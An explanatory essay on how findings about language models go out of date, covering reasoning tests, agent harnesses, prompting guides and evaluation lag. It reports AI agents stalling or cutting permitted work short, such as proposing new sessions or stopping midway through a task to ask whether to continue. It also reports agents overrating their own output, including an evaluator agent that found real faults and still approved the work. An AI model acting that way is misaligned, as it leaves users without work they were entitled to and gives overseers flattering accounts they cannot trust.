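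How well models combine facts also depends on the kind of intermediate answer they need. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2025) reports that the best models combined facts 80% of the time when the unstated intermediate answer was a country and only 5% when it was a year. According to *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), earlier analyses found that models often work out the intermediate answer correctly and then fail to use it.

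### Chains of two, three and four facts

In January 2026 Greenblatt tested models on facts they had learnt in their original training. One question was which element's atomic number equals Nikola Tesla's age at death. Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon. Greenblatt chose facts that were unlikely to appear together and made sure that always guessing the most common answer would score below 5%. Opus 4.5 knew 99.7% of the individual facts.

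With counting to 300 as filler, Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of the two-step questions and 34% of the three-step ones, compared with 46% and 18% without filler. GPT-4 scored 9.7% and 3.9%. In one three-step question that Gemini answered correctly with filler, the task was to name the flower of the US state whose place in the order of joining the union matches Pushkin's age at death. Pushkin died at 37, Nebraska was the 37th state, and its flower is the goldenrod.

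Gemini's figures are somewhat less certain because the model could have reasoned without the software reporting it, even though Greenblatt limited its replies to 20 tokens. Greenblatt put the chance that such reasoning had greatly inflated the scores at a little under 10%.

No model did clearly better than chance on four-step questions. If Gemini had completed the fourth step as often as the third, it would have answered about 19% of them. The actual drop was sharper, which would fit a model having too few layers for the fourth step, though Greenblatt did not test that explanation.

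Progress was uneven here too. Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 31% of the two-step questions and 7% of the three-step ones, which was better than the newer Opus 4.5, even though Opus 4.5 had beaten it on mathematics. The results also depended on the choice of facts, since with better-known facts Opus 4's score rose to 52% while Gemini 3 Pro's fell to 53%.

These results also settled a prediction from January 2023, when the researcher Leo Gao suggested that future models would still struggle to combine facts without written reasoning. Gao set two test questions for the start of 2026. The easier question was the atomic number of uranium plus Euler's age at death (92 + 76 = 168). Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each got it right in all 128 attempts. The harder one was which element has an atomic number equal to Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube (76 + 6 = 82, which is lead). Gemini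 3 Pro was right 80% of the time with filler and 20% without, while Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 failed every time.

The belief still holds for some small models. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports tests of models with up to 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens of text. The models were given three people's birth years, along with the name of another person born in the same year as each, and had to give the birth year of one person from the second group. Guessing among the three years would be right a third of the time. The best models were right about 50% of the time, and they lost most of that advantage over guessing when the prompt included 500 tokens of unrelated text. Shi's models are about the same size but combined facts more reliably, perhaps because their developers trained them on at least ten times as much text.

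Users who need a correct answer are still better off letting the model reason in writing. Opus 4.5 correctly answered 96.8% of Greenblatt's fact chains, including the four-step ones, when it could reason first. Filler is useful mainly when a product must reply with only the answer. A developer would have to test it on the particular model, since the same string of numbers helped Gemini 3 Pro with trivia but may have hurt it in arithmetic.

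## What developers removed from deployed systems when models changed

An agent's harness, the code and prompts around the model, reflects what its developers thought the model could not do alone. Developers who expect a model to lose track of a large job write software that splits the job up, and those who expect it to delete the wrong files add a rule to the system prompt. They can test each belief by removing the part based on it and seeing whether the product gets worse.

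An Anthropic engineer described such a harness in 2026, which has Claude build a complete web application from a request of one to four sentences. The table lists the harness's main parts and the weakness that led the engineer to include each one.

| Part of the harness | Expected weakness | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Context resets | The model rushes to finish near its context limit | Removed with Opus 4.5 |
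| Sprints, each covering one feature | The model loses coherence on a large build | Removed with Opus 4.6 |
| Planner | The model builds too little from a short request | Kept |
| Separate evaluator | The model rates its own work too highly | Kept, but moved to the end of the run |

### Context resets

The resets date from an earlier harness for Sonnet 4.5. In that version, one agent turned a specification into a task list, and another coded one feature at a time and left notes for the next session. Sonnet 4.5 tended to rush near its context limit, which the engineers called "context anxiety".

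When a context window fills up, developers usually use compaction, which replaces the older part of the conversation with a summary and lets the same agent continue. Compaction alone did not stop Sonnet 4.5 from rushing, so the engineers used full resets, after which a new agent had only a handover note to work from.

Similar advice soon appeared in public. In October 2025, Anthropic's prompting guide suggested starting with an empty context window instead of using compaction, because Sonnet 4.5 was very good at working out a project's state from its files.

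With Opus 4.5, the engineer could drop the resets and run each build as one continuous session. Compaction, which had not been enough for Sonnet 4.5, was now enough to handle the growing history.

The problem returned in a milder form with a later model. According to Anthropic's guide to Claude Fable 5, the model occasionally proposes a new session or cuts its work short in very long sessions. This happens most often when the harness shows it a countdown of its remaining tokens. Developers can fix this without bringing back resets. The guide suggests hiding the countdown or adding a line that tells the model it has plenty of context left.

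### Memory across Claude versions

Anthropic also measured how well successive models use compaction on BrowseComp, which tests whether agents can find information by searching the web. Its searches can require more than one context window. Sonnet 4.5 scored 43% regardless of its compaction budget. With the same setup, Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 reached 84%.

A team that tested Sonnet 4.5 would have correctly concluded that a larger budget didn't help that model. If the team had recorded this as a fact about Claude, it would have been wrong about the next model. The newer models are probably also better at searching, so memory may explain only part of the rise from 43% to 84%. The stronger evidence is that a larger budget helped Opus 4.5 but not Sonnet 4.5.

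Sonnet 4.5 could still benefit from another kind of memory. A folder for saving notes raised its score on BrowseComp-Plus, a related test, from 60.4% to 67.2%.

The notes themselves also improved. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, playing a Pokémon game, mostly wrote down what other characters said. After 14,000 steps, it had only reached the game's second town and had written 31 files, two of which contained nearly the same information about caterpillar Pokémon. After the same number of steps, Opus 4.6 had won three gym badges and had ten files sorted into folders. One file listed lessons from its failures.

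Many harnesses also feed the full result of every tool call back to the model, on the assumption that the model needs to read it before acting again. This is wasteful if the model needs only one column of a large table. When Anthropic let Opus 4.6 write code to filter the results first, its BrowseComp score rose from 45.3% to 61.6%. Both scores come from a different set-up than the 84%.

### Taking a harness apart

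The application-building harness used three agents. A planner expanded the request into a full specification, a generator wrote the code, and an evaluator opened the running application in a browser and clicked through it like a user. Before each sprint, the generator and evaluator agreed on a written list of what would count as finished. One sprint's list had 27 items.

The engineer first compared the harness with Opus 4.5 working alone on a request for a program that makes retro video games. The version Opus 4.5 built alone looked plausible, but the characters in the game did not respond to the controls. With the harness, the planner specified 16 features over ten sprints, and the engineer could play the result. The harness run cost more than 20 times as much.

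To make the harness cheaper, the engineer first cut it back radically while trying some new ideas. The results got worse, and it was hard to tell which of the missing parts had mattered. The engineer then removed one part at a time and checked the effect.

Anthropic released Opus 4.6 during this work, and the engineer removed the sprints. Without them, the new generator worked coherently for more than two hours on a browser-based music production program. The whole run took about four hours and cost $124.

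The planner stayed because without it the generator started coding straight away and produced an application with fewer features. The evaluator's usefulness depended on how hard the job was for the model. Opus 4.5 had been working near the limit of its ability, so the evaluator found significant faults throughout. Opus 4.6 could do more of the work reliably, and checking was unnecessary on those parts. But the evaluator still found that users of the music program could not drag clips along the timeline and that the record button did not record.

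A separate evaluator helps because models tend to praise their own work. The engineer found it much easier to make a second agent strict than to make the generator critical of itself. But early versions of the evaluator found real faults and then reasoned that the work should be approved anyway. The engineer repeatedly read the evaluator's logs, looked for judgements that seemed wrong and rewrote its prompt.

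The engineer writes that Opus 4.5 had needed the sprints, but does not describe running it with the planner and evaluator but no sprints. Opus 4.5 built the game maker with sprints, and Opus 4.6 built a different program without them. Opus 4.5 might also have managed without sprints, as Opus 4.6 evidently did.

Anthropic's current guides give different advice about evaluators because the models differ. For Fable 5, the company recommends having separate agents with empty context windows check the work, and reports that they tend to do better than self-criticism. Opus 5 checks its work unprompted, so *Prompting Claude Opus 5* tells developers to remove separate verification steps from both the harness and the prompt. A company that uses both models would need two versions of its harness.

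### Claude Code's shorter system prompt

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. In July 2026, Anthropic announced that it had removed over 80% of the agent's system prompt for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, "with no measurable loss on our coding evaluations". Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, described the changes as a series of old and new practices.

Claude's old prompt contained firm rules, including one to write no comments in code by default, and never more than one short line. Shihipar acknowledges that this rule was wrong for some requests, since a user might want more comments and complicated code may need a long explanation. But without it, older models often wrote incorrect comments, so the team accepted the trade-off. In the new prompt, the team tells Claude to write code that "reads like the surrounding code", including in how many comments it has.

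A rule like this can improve one model's results and worsen the next model's. If the rule gives the right result in 90% of cases, following it helps a model whose own judgement is right 70% of the time but hurts one that is right 95% of the time.

Cat Wu, also on the Claude Code team, gave a similar account in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026). When the team reviewed the prompt, it found instructions that were right about 90% of the time. One was to always verify changes to the user interface, which makes little sense when a user asks for a quick correction to a line of text. Wu advises asking how a well-intentioned person might misread an instruction, because the model receives it with every request.

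Rules can also contradict each other. In records of its staff's use of Claude, Anthropic found single requests that contained both "leave documentation as appropriate" and "DO NOT add comments", because instructions came from the system prompt, the user and other instruction files. Claude could usually work out what the user wanted, but it needed extra reasoning to resolve the conflict.

Second, the team dropped its examples of how to use tools, which Shihipar had found too narrow for the newest models. The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt* quotes him as saying that the model is "more imaginative than the examples we give it". The team now puts the same information into the design of the tools. For instance, the to-do list tool accepts only three values for a task's status: pending, in progress and completed. These options suggest how to use the list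 without an example.

Willison, whose top prompting tips include giving examples, replied that this "kind of breaks my prompting model a little bit". Shihipar had been surprised too. They were discussing how an agent chooses to use its tools, so their conversation doesn't contradict the controlled tests in which examples helped by showing exactly what output a task required.

The third change was to stop repeating instructions. Anthropic's *Get the most from Claude Opus 4.6* says that earlier models sometimes needed instructions repeated, and that some gave more weight to the end of the context window than to the start. Claude Code's prompt therefore explained certain tools twice, once in the main text and once in each tool's description. The team deleted the explanations in the main text.

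Some of the missing text was only moved. Detailed instructions for reviewing and verifying code used to be in every request and are now in separate files that Claude opens when it needs them. The 80% figure therefore overstates how much guidance the newest models can do without.

The cut applies only to the strongest models. Wu told Willison that the team now keeps a different system prompt for each model and older models still get the full one. New releases do not always bring large cuts. When Claude Code 2.0 came out with Sonnet 4.5, the system prompt shrank by only about 10%, from 188 lines to 169, according to *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* (2025).

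Old instructions sometimes fail for reasons unrelated to the model's ability. Anthropic tries to prevent people from extracting the private reasoning of its newest models, so a prompt that asks Fable 5 to write out its internal reasoning in the answer can trigger a refusal. Products with a fallback then send the request to the older Opus 4.8. A developer who left in a "show your thinking" instruction might be getting answers from a weaker model without knowing it.

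### OpenAI's migration guides

OpenAI also tells customers to shorten their prompts, but its advice on how to do so has varied. In April 2026 it released a prompting guide for GPT-5.5. The accompanying *Using GPT-5.5* tells developers to begin with "a fresh baseline" and not treat the model as a drop-in replacement for GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.4. It advises them to write the smallest prompt that still makes the product do its job, then add to it based on tests with typical requests.

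The guide recommends describing the result and letting the model choose the steps. A customer-service prompt might tell the model to decide whether the customer is eligible, complete any permitted action before replying, and report anything that prevents it from finishing. Developers should use words such as "always" and "never" only for rules without exceptions, such as safety rules. They can also delete the current date, which GPT-5.5 already knows.

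The Decoder's *OpenAI says old prompts are holding GPT-5.5 back* reports that modest role definitions are back in favour. OpenAI's suggested prompt opens with one or two sentences on the model's "function, context, and job", without claiming that it is a leading expert. This is compatible with the tests of expert personas, which found no general gain in accuracy, because a job description specifies the task.

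The figures that came with the advice for GPT-5.6 spread widely. *Outcome-First Prompting* (Vaughan, 2026) reported that shorter system prompts had raised scores by 10–15% in OpenAI's internal tests of coding agents, and told developers still using long GPT-5.5-era instructions that they were "actively degrading" their results.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* confirms the figures but makes a weaker claim. They come from "a sample" of internal test runs, in which shorter system prompts also reduced total tokens by 41–66% and cost by 33–67%. OpenAI calls the ranges "directional" and warns that results will vary. It does not say how many runs the sample contained, how it chose them or what it removed from the prompts. It is also unclear whether 10% means ten percentage points, which would take an agent that solved 60% of its tasks to 70%, or a tenth of the original score, which would take it to 66%.

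Unlike the GPT-5.5 guide, the GPT-5.6 guide also recommends that developers start with a prompt that already works, remove one group of instructions, examples or tools at a time, and run the same tests after each change. The Anthropic engineer did something similar after the radical cut failed. This method is slower than starting again, but a developer who starts again can easily lose an instruction that prevented a rare failure, and will not notice unless a test covers that failure.

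Prompts do not get steadily shorter, because new models have different tendencies. GPT-5.6 is more concise than GPT-5.5, so OpenAI warns that an old instruction to "be concise" may make its answers too short. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* reports that the next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, tends to give detailed answers with many lists and tables, and supplies several paragraphs of style instructions to counter this.

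OpenAI's advice on how independently its models should act also changed direction. GPT-5.6 could be proactive, so its guide told developers to define which actions needed approval. GPT-6 Astra is more likely to stop for user input, and its guide offers three long prompts instructing it to continue. Astra also responds more strongly to instructions in files that an agent reads as it works. An unclear or conflicting line there can make it pause early, so OpenAI "strongly" recommends checking all of these files. Developers who followed the GPT-5.6 advice by writing careful approval rules may have to loosen them for Astra.

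Anthropic now publishes a prompting guide for each model, which lists how the model differs from its predecessor. For Sonnet 5.5, the differences include how much initiative it takes, how it verifies code and how it reports progress.

### What a vendor's deletion can prove

When Anthropic deletes most of a system prompt and customers keep using the product, that is good evidence that the strongest models do not need the deleted text for that product. But announcements of such changes do not include the ablations, which are tests in which developers remove one part of a system, keep everything else the same and measure the result.

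Without ablations, outsiders cannot tell which deletions mattered. If removing the examples raised a score by two points and removing the rules lowered it by two, the score would not change, and a developer who copied both deletions would miss the gain from removing only the examples. OpenAI's 10–15% gain is also hard to attribute, since most of it could come from deleting a few contradictory lines.

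The meaning of "no measurable loss" also depends on how small a loss the tests could detect. Suppose a test has 500 tasks and the model has an 80% chance of solving each one. Two runs with identical prompts could differ by up to five percentage points by chance, so a real loss of two points would usually go unnoticed. More runs would narrow this margin, but Anthropic has not published how many tasks or runs it used.

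Some losses may not show up in coding tests. Wu told Willison that the team is not completely confident in its prompt changes. The team began with tests of whether Claude fixes bugs correctly, and is still adding tests for behaviour that annoys users, such as telling them it is time to sleep or stopping after two parts of a five-part task to ask whether to continue.

Removing one part at a time can also mislead when two parts do the same job. Taking out either one changes nothing, so an engineer who restores each part before testing the next may conclude that neither is needed. Claude Code's duplicated tool instructions overlapped in this way.

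Outsiders can check only a little of this. Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its consumer apps but not for Claude Code, as Willison (2026) noted in September, though parts of Claude Code's instructions are visible while it runs. Outsiders can use a captured prompt to confirm that some text was removed, but not that Claude works equally well without it.

Vendors rarely publish results for the new prompt on the old model. If Anthropic had tested the short prompt on Opus 4, it could have shown whether the new models had made the text it removed unnecessary or whether much of that text had never helped.

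### Newer models that handled a tool worse

A stronger model can also need a system component that its predecessor did not. In July 2026 the programmer Armin Ronacher reported in *Better Models* that Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 made mistakes with an editing tool that older Claude models had used correctly.

Pi is a coding agent with only four tools, for reading, writing and editing files and for running commands. repo-explainer's *Pi* quotes the agent's creator, Mario Zechner, as arguing that the leading models have been trained so much on coding tasks that they do not need a 10,000-token system prompt to explain what a coding agent is.

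To edit a file with Pi, the model sends a list of changes, each with a field for the old text and a field for the new text. The newer Claude models sometimes added invented fields such as "requireUnique", "notes" and "cost". In the cases Ronacher inspected, the old and new text were exactly right. But Pi rejects any request with unknown fields, so the model had to try again.

The fault did not appear when Ronacher gave Opus 4.8 a simple editing request in a new session. It appeared when he continued another user's long session, where about 20% of the model's edits then failed. Removing the model's earlier reasoning from the history halved the failure rate.

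Ronacher suspects that the cause is training inside Claude Code or something very similar. Claude Code's editing tool has a simpler format, with one pair of old and new texts and an optional extra field. The program also accepts several alternative names for its fields and silently discards unknown ones. If Anthropic trains its models in such a harness, a slightly malformed request still completes the task and earns the reward, so training does little to discourage such requests. Ronacher guesses that Opus 4.8 has learnt to use an optional extra field and makes up a name for one when Pi does not offer it.

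This explanation fits the variety of invented names and the fact that older models did not have the problem. It does not by itself explain why removing earlier reasoning helped, and nobody outside Anthropic can check how the company trained the models. The 20% figure comes from one user's session, so it is weak evidence of how often the fault occurs in general. The OpenAI coding models that Ronacher tested did not have the fault, but he did not test GPT-5.6.

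When Opus 4.5 came out, it adapted very well to unfamiliar editing tools, so Ronacher concluded that future models would handle any tool with good enough instructions. This was not true of Opus 4.8. If Ronacher is right about the cause, the training that made Zechner's short system prompt possible also made the models worse at using Pi's tool.

Turning on Anthropic's strict mode eliminated the errors in Ronacher's runs. This added restriction appears to prevent the model from producing any field that the tool's definition does not list. Ronacher had been wary of such restrictions because they can lower output quality, but now thinks that harnesses need a stronger guarantee of this kind. Strict mode is not available for every tool, because Anthropic rejects definitions that are too complex.

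## How fast beliefs expire and how fast people notice

Nobody has measured a half-life for beliefs about language models, which would be the time it takes half of those beliefs to expire. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) audits 40 published tests of AI models, but it uses "half-lives" as a metaphor and doesn't estimate a rate of decay.

The closest measurement is of how long scientists keep using a model. In *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, Trišović (2026) examined more than 108,000 papers that cite 62 models, and counted the papers that used each model as a research tool. Use usually rose to a peak and then fell. Trišović defined a model's lifespan as the time its use stayed above half the peak, and found that lifespans were 23% shorter with each later year of release. Use peaked about four years after release for models from 2019, and a year and a half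 for models from 2023.

The data end in 2025, which may explain part of this difference. A model from 2023 had at most three years to peak, and Trišović excluded models whose use was still rising. The trend still held among models above a minimum age. But people also drop a model because a cheaper one comes out or the developer withdraws it, and what they learnt from it may still be true of its successor.

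### The age of the models in published tests

More is known about how old models are when tests of them are published. *When Technology Outruns Science* (Gabashvili, 2026) covers 1,845 publications from 2023 to 2026, many of them medical, that evaluate language models. At publication, the newest model in each was a median of 474 days old, or nearly 16 months. Among the 2026 publications whose newest model had an identifiable successor, 97% came out after that successor.

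Slow peer review accounts for only part of the delay. For journal articles with a known submission date, the newest model in each article was already a median of 299 days old when the journal received the manuscript. Publication took a median of another 137 days.

In medicine, the most rigorous studies tend to test the oldest models. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) examined 11,628 records. The median randomised trial evaluated a model released 21 months earlier, while the median preprint evaluated one released 3 months earlier. About 62% of the trials tested a model family that its developer had stopped updating, compared with 16% of the preprints, and this explains more of the gap than the length of trials does. Among studies of families still in development, trials were no further behind than other designs, though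 there were only 22 such trials.

In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) measured how much weaker the tested models were, which age in days does not show. They used an index of ability to compare the models in 12,668 papers with the most capable public model at the time of testing. The median gap was about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and it was growing. However, they had to estimate most of the testing dates, and the gap was only about a third as large in the 746 papers that stated one.

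About half of the abstracts that Gringras and Salahshoor audited drew conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the models tested. Iacono points out that a statement such as "GPT-4o scored 68% in September 2024" stays true, but can become false with the next release if it is reworded as a claim about language models in general. Only three of the 40 records in Iacono's audit clearly included a repeat of any test on a successor model.

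### How medical researchers timed the ageing of reviews

Medical researchers have a method for measuring how long findings last. In *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?*, Shojania and colleagues (2007) examined 100 reviews published between 1995 and 2005, each combining the results of several trials of a treatment. They defined signs that a review needed updating, including a change of at least 50% in the size of a main effect and new information about harm.

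Such a sign appeared for 57 of the reviews, and the median time until it appeared was 5.5 years. In 7% of cases it had appeared by the time the review came out.

The other 43 reviews were unfinished observations. A review that has gone eight years without a sign of being out of date has a lifetime of at least eight years, but nobody knows how much longer it will last. Shojania and colleagues used survival analysis, a branch of statistics that counts those eight years. Leaving such reviews out would have made the typical lifetime look much shorter, because only the ones that aged quickly would remain.

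How fast a belief expires also depends on what counts as expiry. *Time-to-update of systematic reviews relative to the availability of new evidence* followed reviews that the Cochrane organisation published in 2010. Of 204 updated reviews with a combined result for their main outcome, only 8 changed their conclusion. Most of the updates added no new trials to that result, so it often had no reason to change. Even so, the older reviews' conclusions usually still held. The belief that examples improve a model's answers could likewise expire when the gain halves, when it disappears, or when examples start to do harm, and each definition would give a different date.

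### A half-life from five beliefs

The same method works for beliefs about language models. A belief's lifetime runs from the first published evidence for it until it expires, which is when its detection lag begins.

The table applies this to five beliefs, using the earliest plausible expiry for the filler text and the latest for multiplication.

| Belief | First evidence | Expiry | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
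| Claude needs context resets on long jobs | September 2025 | November 2025 (Opus 4.5) | 2 |
| Models cannot combine two facts without writing | November 2024 | May 2025 (Claude Opus 4) | 6 |
| Models cannot use filler or repeated text | August 2023 | March 2024 (Claude 3 Opus) | 7 |
| Models cannot multiply nine-digit numbers | May 2025 | By June 2026 | At most 13 |
| Models cannot reliably add very long numbers when answering directly | February 2026 | None by December 2026 | 10 so far |

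If beliefs expire at a constant rate, the best estimate of that rate is the number of expiries divided by the total time observed. Here there are four expiries in 2 + 6 + 7 + 13 + 10 = 38 months. The half-life follows from the rate:

half-life = 0.693 × 38 ÷ 4 ≈ 6.6 months

The 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. The belief about addition has not expired, so it adds ten months to the total but nothing to the number of expiries. Leaving it out would lower the half-life to 4.9 months, and wrongly counting it as expired would lower it to 5.3 months.

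The median lifetime can also be estimated without assuming a constant rate. Four of the five beliefs lasted beyond the second month, three beyond the sixth and two beyond the seventh, so the median is 7 months. This agrees with the constant-rate estimate, which suggests the arithmetic is right, but five cases are very few. Even if they were a random sample, they would be compatible with a true half-life anywhere from about 2.5 to 24 months.

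Some of the dates are also doubtful. The date for context resets is firm, since Anthropic released Opus 4.5 eight weeks after Sonnet 4.5. The belief about combining facts is much harder to date, because its broad form was already false when researchers named the "two-hop curse". The six months in the table apply only to the narrower belief that models can't answer a substantial share of two-step questions about ordinary facts, and a model earlier than Opus 4 may already have disproved it.

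The seven-month lifetime for the belief about filler text depends on the weak result for Claude 3 Opus. If we count to the first models that clearly gained from filler itself, the lifetime is about 20 months. The estimate for nine-digit multiplication may be too long. GPT-5.5, one of the models that succeeded in June 2026, had been available since April, so the belief lasted at most 11 months. It may have been false from the start, given how well o1 had done in Deng's 2024 test.

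The shortest plausible lifetimes give a half-life of about 3 months, and the longest give about 9 months. The small number of cases adds further uncertainty.

### Why a collection of expired beliefs misleads

The five beliefs are not a random sample. Engineers write about a workaround when they remove it, and people are more likely to publish a re-test if it finds a change, so beliefs that stay true get written about less.

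Suppose the list also included five beliefs that have each stood for 24 months and still hold. They would add 120 months and no expiries:

half-life = 0.693 × 158 ÷ 4 ≈ 27 months

The half-life is four times as long, even though nothing about the original five beliefs has changed. More than half of the ten beliefs would still hold after 24 months, so the data would no longer show a median lifetime. Long-lasting beliefs are not hard to find. Researchers showed in January 2022 that writing out their working helps models with multi-step arithmetic problems, and it still does.

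Whether the half-life is 7 or 27 months matters to anyone reading published tests. Suppose a paper describes weaknesses of a model that came out 16 months earlier, about the median age in Gabashvili's collection. Only about a fifth of them would still hold for the newest models with the shorter half-life, compared with about two-thirds with the longer one.

Selection can also make beliefs look more durable than they are, because a belief counts as standing until someone shows that it no longer holds, and nobody re-tests most beliefs. The table lists the belief about long addition as standing partly because the test that supported it used models from 2025 and earlier. A 2026 model may already add 100-digit numbers correctly.

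A sound study would choose its beliefs before checking whether they still held, as Shojania and colleagues did with medical reviews. A researcher could take every piece of advice in the prompting guides of a particular month, set a pass mark for each, and test it on every leading model released afterwards. Even then, the beliefs wouldn't expire independently. One change in training can make several outdated at once, as instruction tuning did, so 50 beliefs could provide much less information than 50 medical reviews.

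### When re-tests are rare

A re-test shows that a belief has expired since the previous test, but not when. The 13 months for nine-digit multiplication, for example, are the gap between two rounds of Anand's test. If that belief expired just after the first round, the half-life for the five beliefs would be 4.3 months instead of 6.6.

Using the re-test date as the expiry date always makes a belief seem to last longer than it did. With one test a year, the recorded expiry would be late by six months or more on average, which is about as long as the half-life. Statistical methods for bracketed dates can allow for this by treating the expiry as falling between the last test the belief passed and the first it failed, but they cannot recover exactly when it happened.

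Researchers can narrow the bracket by testing the models released in between, as Greenblatt did with filler text, if those models are still available. Open-weight models are easier to test later because anyone who has downloaded one can keep it.

### How long detection takes

Detection lags vary even more than lifetimes, from about a week for small Blocksworld problems to between 7 and 21 months for filler text.

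How quickly people noticed that a belief had expired depended mostly on whether someone had a test ready and a reason to run it. The Blocksworld researchers had both, but nobody routinely tested filler text.

Individual users may still not hear of the evidence after it becomes public, and their own experience can mislead them, even about tools they use every day.

### Developers who misjudged their own speed

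Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tested this in a trial at METR, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks they needed to do and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or barred AI tools for each task. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

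The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the study they believed it had cut their time by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed. For a task that would take an hour without AI, they expected to need about 46 minutes, later believed they had needed 48, and actually needed 71.

The developers had little chance of noticing the error, because a developer does a task only once and has no other time to compare it with. Outside experts made the same mistake. Economists predicted a 39% reduction in completion time, and machine-learning researchers predicted 38%.

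The slowdown is less certain than the developers' misjudgement. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 2% to 39%, and fewer than half of the developers had used Cursor before. The projects were also unusually large and strict about quality. Becker and colleagues warned that their results did not rule out future models speeding up developers, even in the same setting.

### Whether the 2025 result is out of date

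METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning developers took 18% less time on tasks when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero change.

METR considers these figures unreliable because more developers were refusing to work without AI. Some would not join the trial, and 30% to 50% of those who did said they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them by hand. The pay had also fallen from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably deterred some people.

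Holding back tasks can hide a large benefit. If a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the rest, it saves 20% of the total time. But if the developer submits only the other six tasks, the trial will show no saving. METR therefore thinks the true speed-up is probably larger than its estimates. The task times were also less reliable for developers who ran several agents at once or worked on something else while an agent was running.

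The 2025 measurement is still good evidence about early-2025 tools. But the general belief many people took from it, that AI slows experienced developers down, was probably out of date by early 2026. METR thought developers were likely getting more of a speed-up by then. METR's data can't show when the belief stopped being true, because the trial was missing the people and tasks that would have shown the change most clearly.

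At least one review has treated the original finding as current after it was updated. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, stated in August that the second trial left the estimate for the original developers "essentially unchanged". The estimate had actually moved from 19% slower to 18% faster. METR's post gives the new figure as "a speedup of -18%", which the reviewers may have misread as another slowdown.

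The finding that people misjudge how much AI helps them has lasted better. When METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report in May, it gave little weight to a survey of how staff used the company's models, partly because METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

### What language researchers believed in 2022

Measuring how beliefs change also requires a record of what people believed at the start, because memory is unreliable. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) provides one from before ChatGPT came out. It reports the results of the NLP Community Metasurvey, which asked researchers in natural language processing in May and June 2022 whether they agreed with various statements and what share of their colleagues they thought would agree. The published results cover 327 active researchers.

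Respondents misjudged their colleagues' views most on the question of scale. Only 17% agreed that bigger versions of existing techniques, with the computing power and data that could exist this century, would be enough to solve any important practical problem in the field. Respondents expected 47% of their colleagues to agree.

Later events have not settled who was right. Models have improved enormously, and scale was a large part of the reason, but developers also added new training methods, including reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, which was not simply a bigger version of what they were doing in early 2022. The statement also covers "any important real-world problem" and allows the rest of the century, so confirming it would take a very long time.

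Half of the respondents thought that some important problems would require explicit representations of grammar or meaning based on linguistic theory. This belief has aged worse, because the leading models since then have learnt to translate, summarise and answer questions without such representations. Strictly speaking, it hasn't expired, because a single important problem that needed them would make it true.

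In the same survey, 30 per cent of respondents expected an "NLP winter", a fall of at least 50 per cent in funding and jobs, within ten years. So far, spending on language models has risen sharply, but the forecast runs until 2032, so it is too early to judge.

The mismatch on scale suggests that blog posts and public arguments can mislead us about when a belief was common. Respondents thought nearly half the field believed in scale alone, when fewer than one in five did. Those who were completely confident in their predictions about colleagues made the largest errors. The survey reached about 5% of the eligible researchers, and it over-represents people in the United States and probably Twitter users.

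### What faster progress implies

If a belief expires when models reach a certain level of ability, faster progress should end it sooner. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate appears in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which Bot Mutiny describes in *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

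Halving the half-life of 6.6 months to 3.3 would count much of the acceleration twice, because about 20 of the 38 months behind the 6.6-month figure fall after October 2025. The acceleration estimate also applies only to Anthropic. When METR included models from all developers, progress was about 1.4 times as fast as before. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that other companies tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

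An index of general ability is also weak evidence about any particular belief. Some beliefs expire because developers change how they train a model, not because it becomes more capable. For instance, the right instructions about length depend on whether the latest model tends to write too much or too little. Beliefs expire only when a new model comes out, so the effect of faster progress on their lifetimes depends on whether it brings more frequent releases or larger improvements in each one.

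Faster progress makes people more likely to hold outdated beliefs, unless they also get faster at noticing. If a belief stays true for an average of 9.5 months, as in the five cases, and people go on believing it for another 7, about 42% of the beliefs they hold at any moment will be out of date. If beliefs stay true for half as long and people take just as long to notice, the share rises to about 60%.

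Even developers may be slow to recognise what their models can do. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of July 2026 was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Outsiders can't easily check when they might have crossed it, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative in its wider assessment, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster.

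## Why these beliefs expire and which ones last

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing that confident intuitions are often wrong, while Gary Klein studied fire commanders whose intuitions were often right. They expected to disagree about when to trust an expert's intuition, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed on two conditions. The environment must have stable regularities, and the person must have had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn them.

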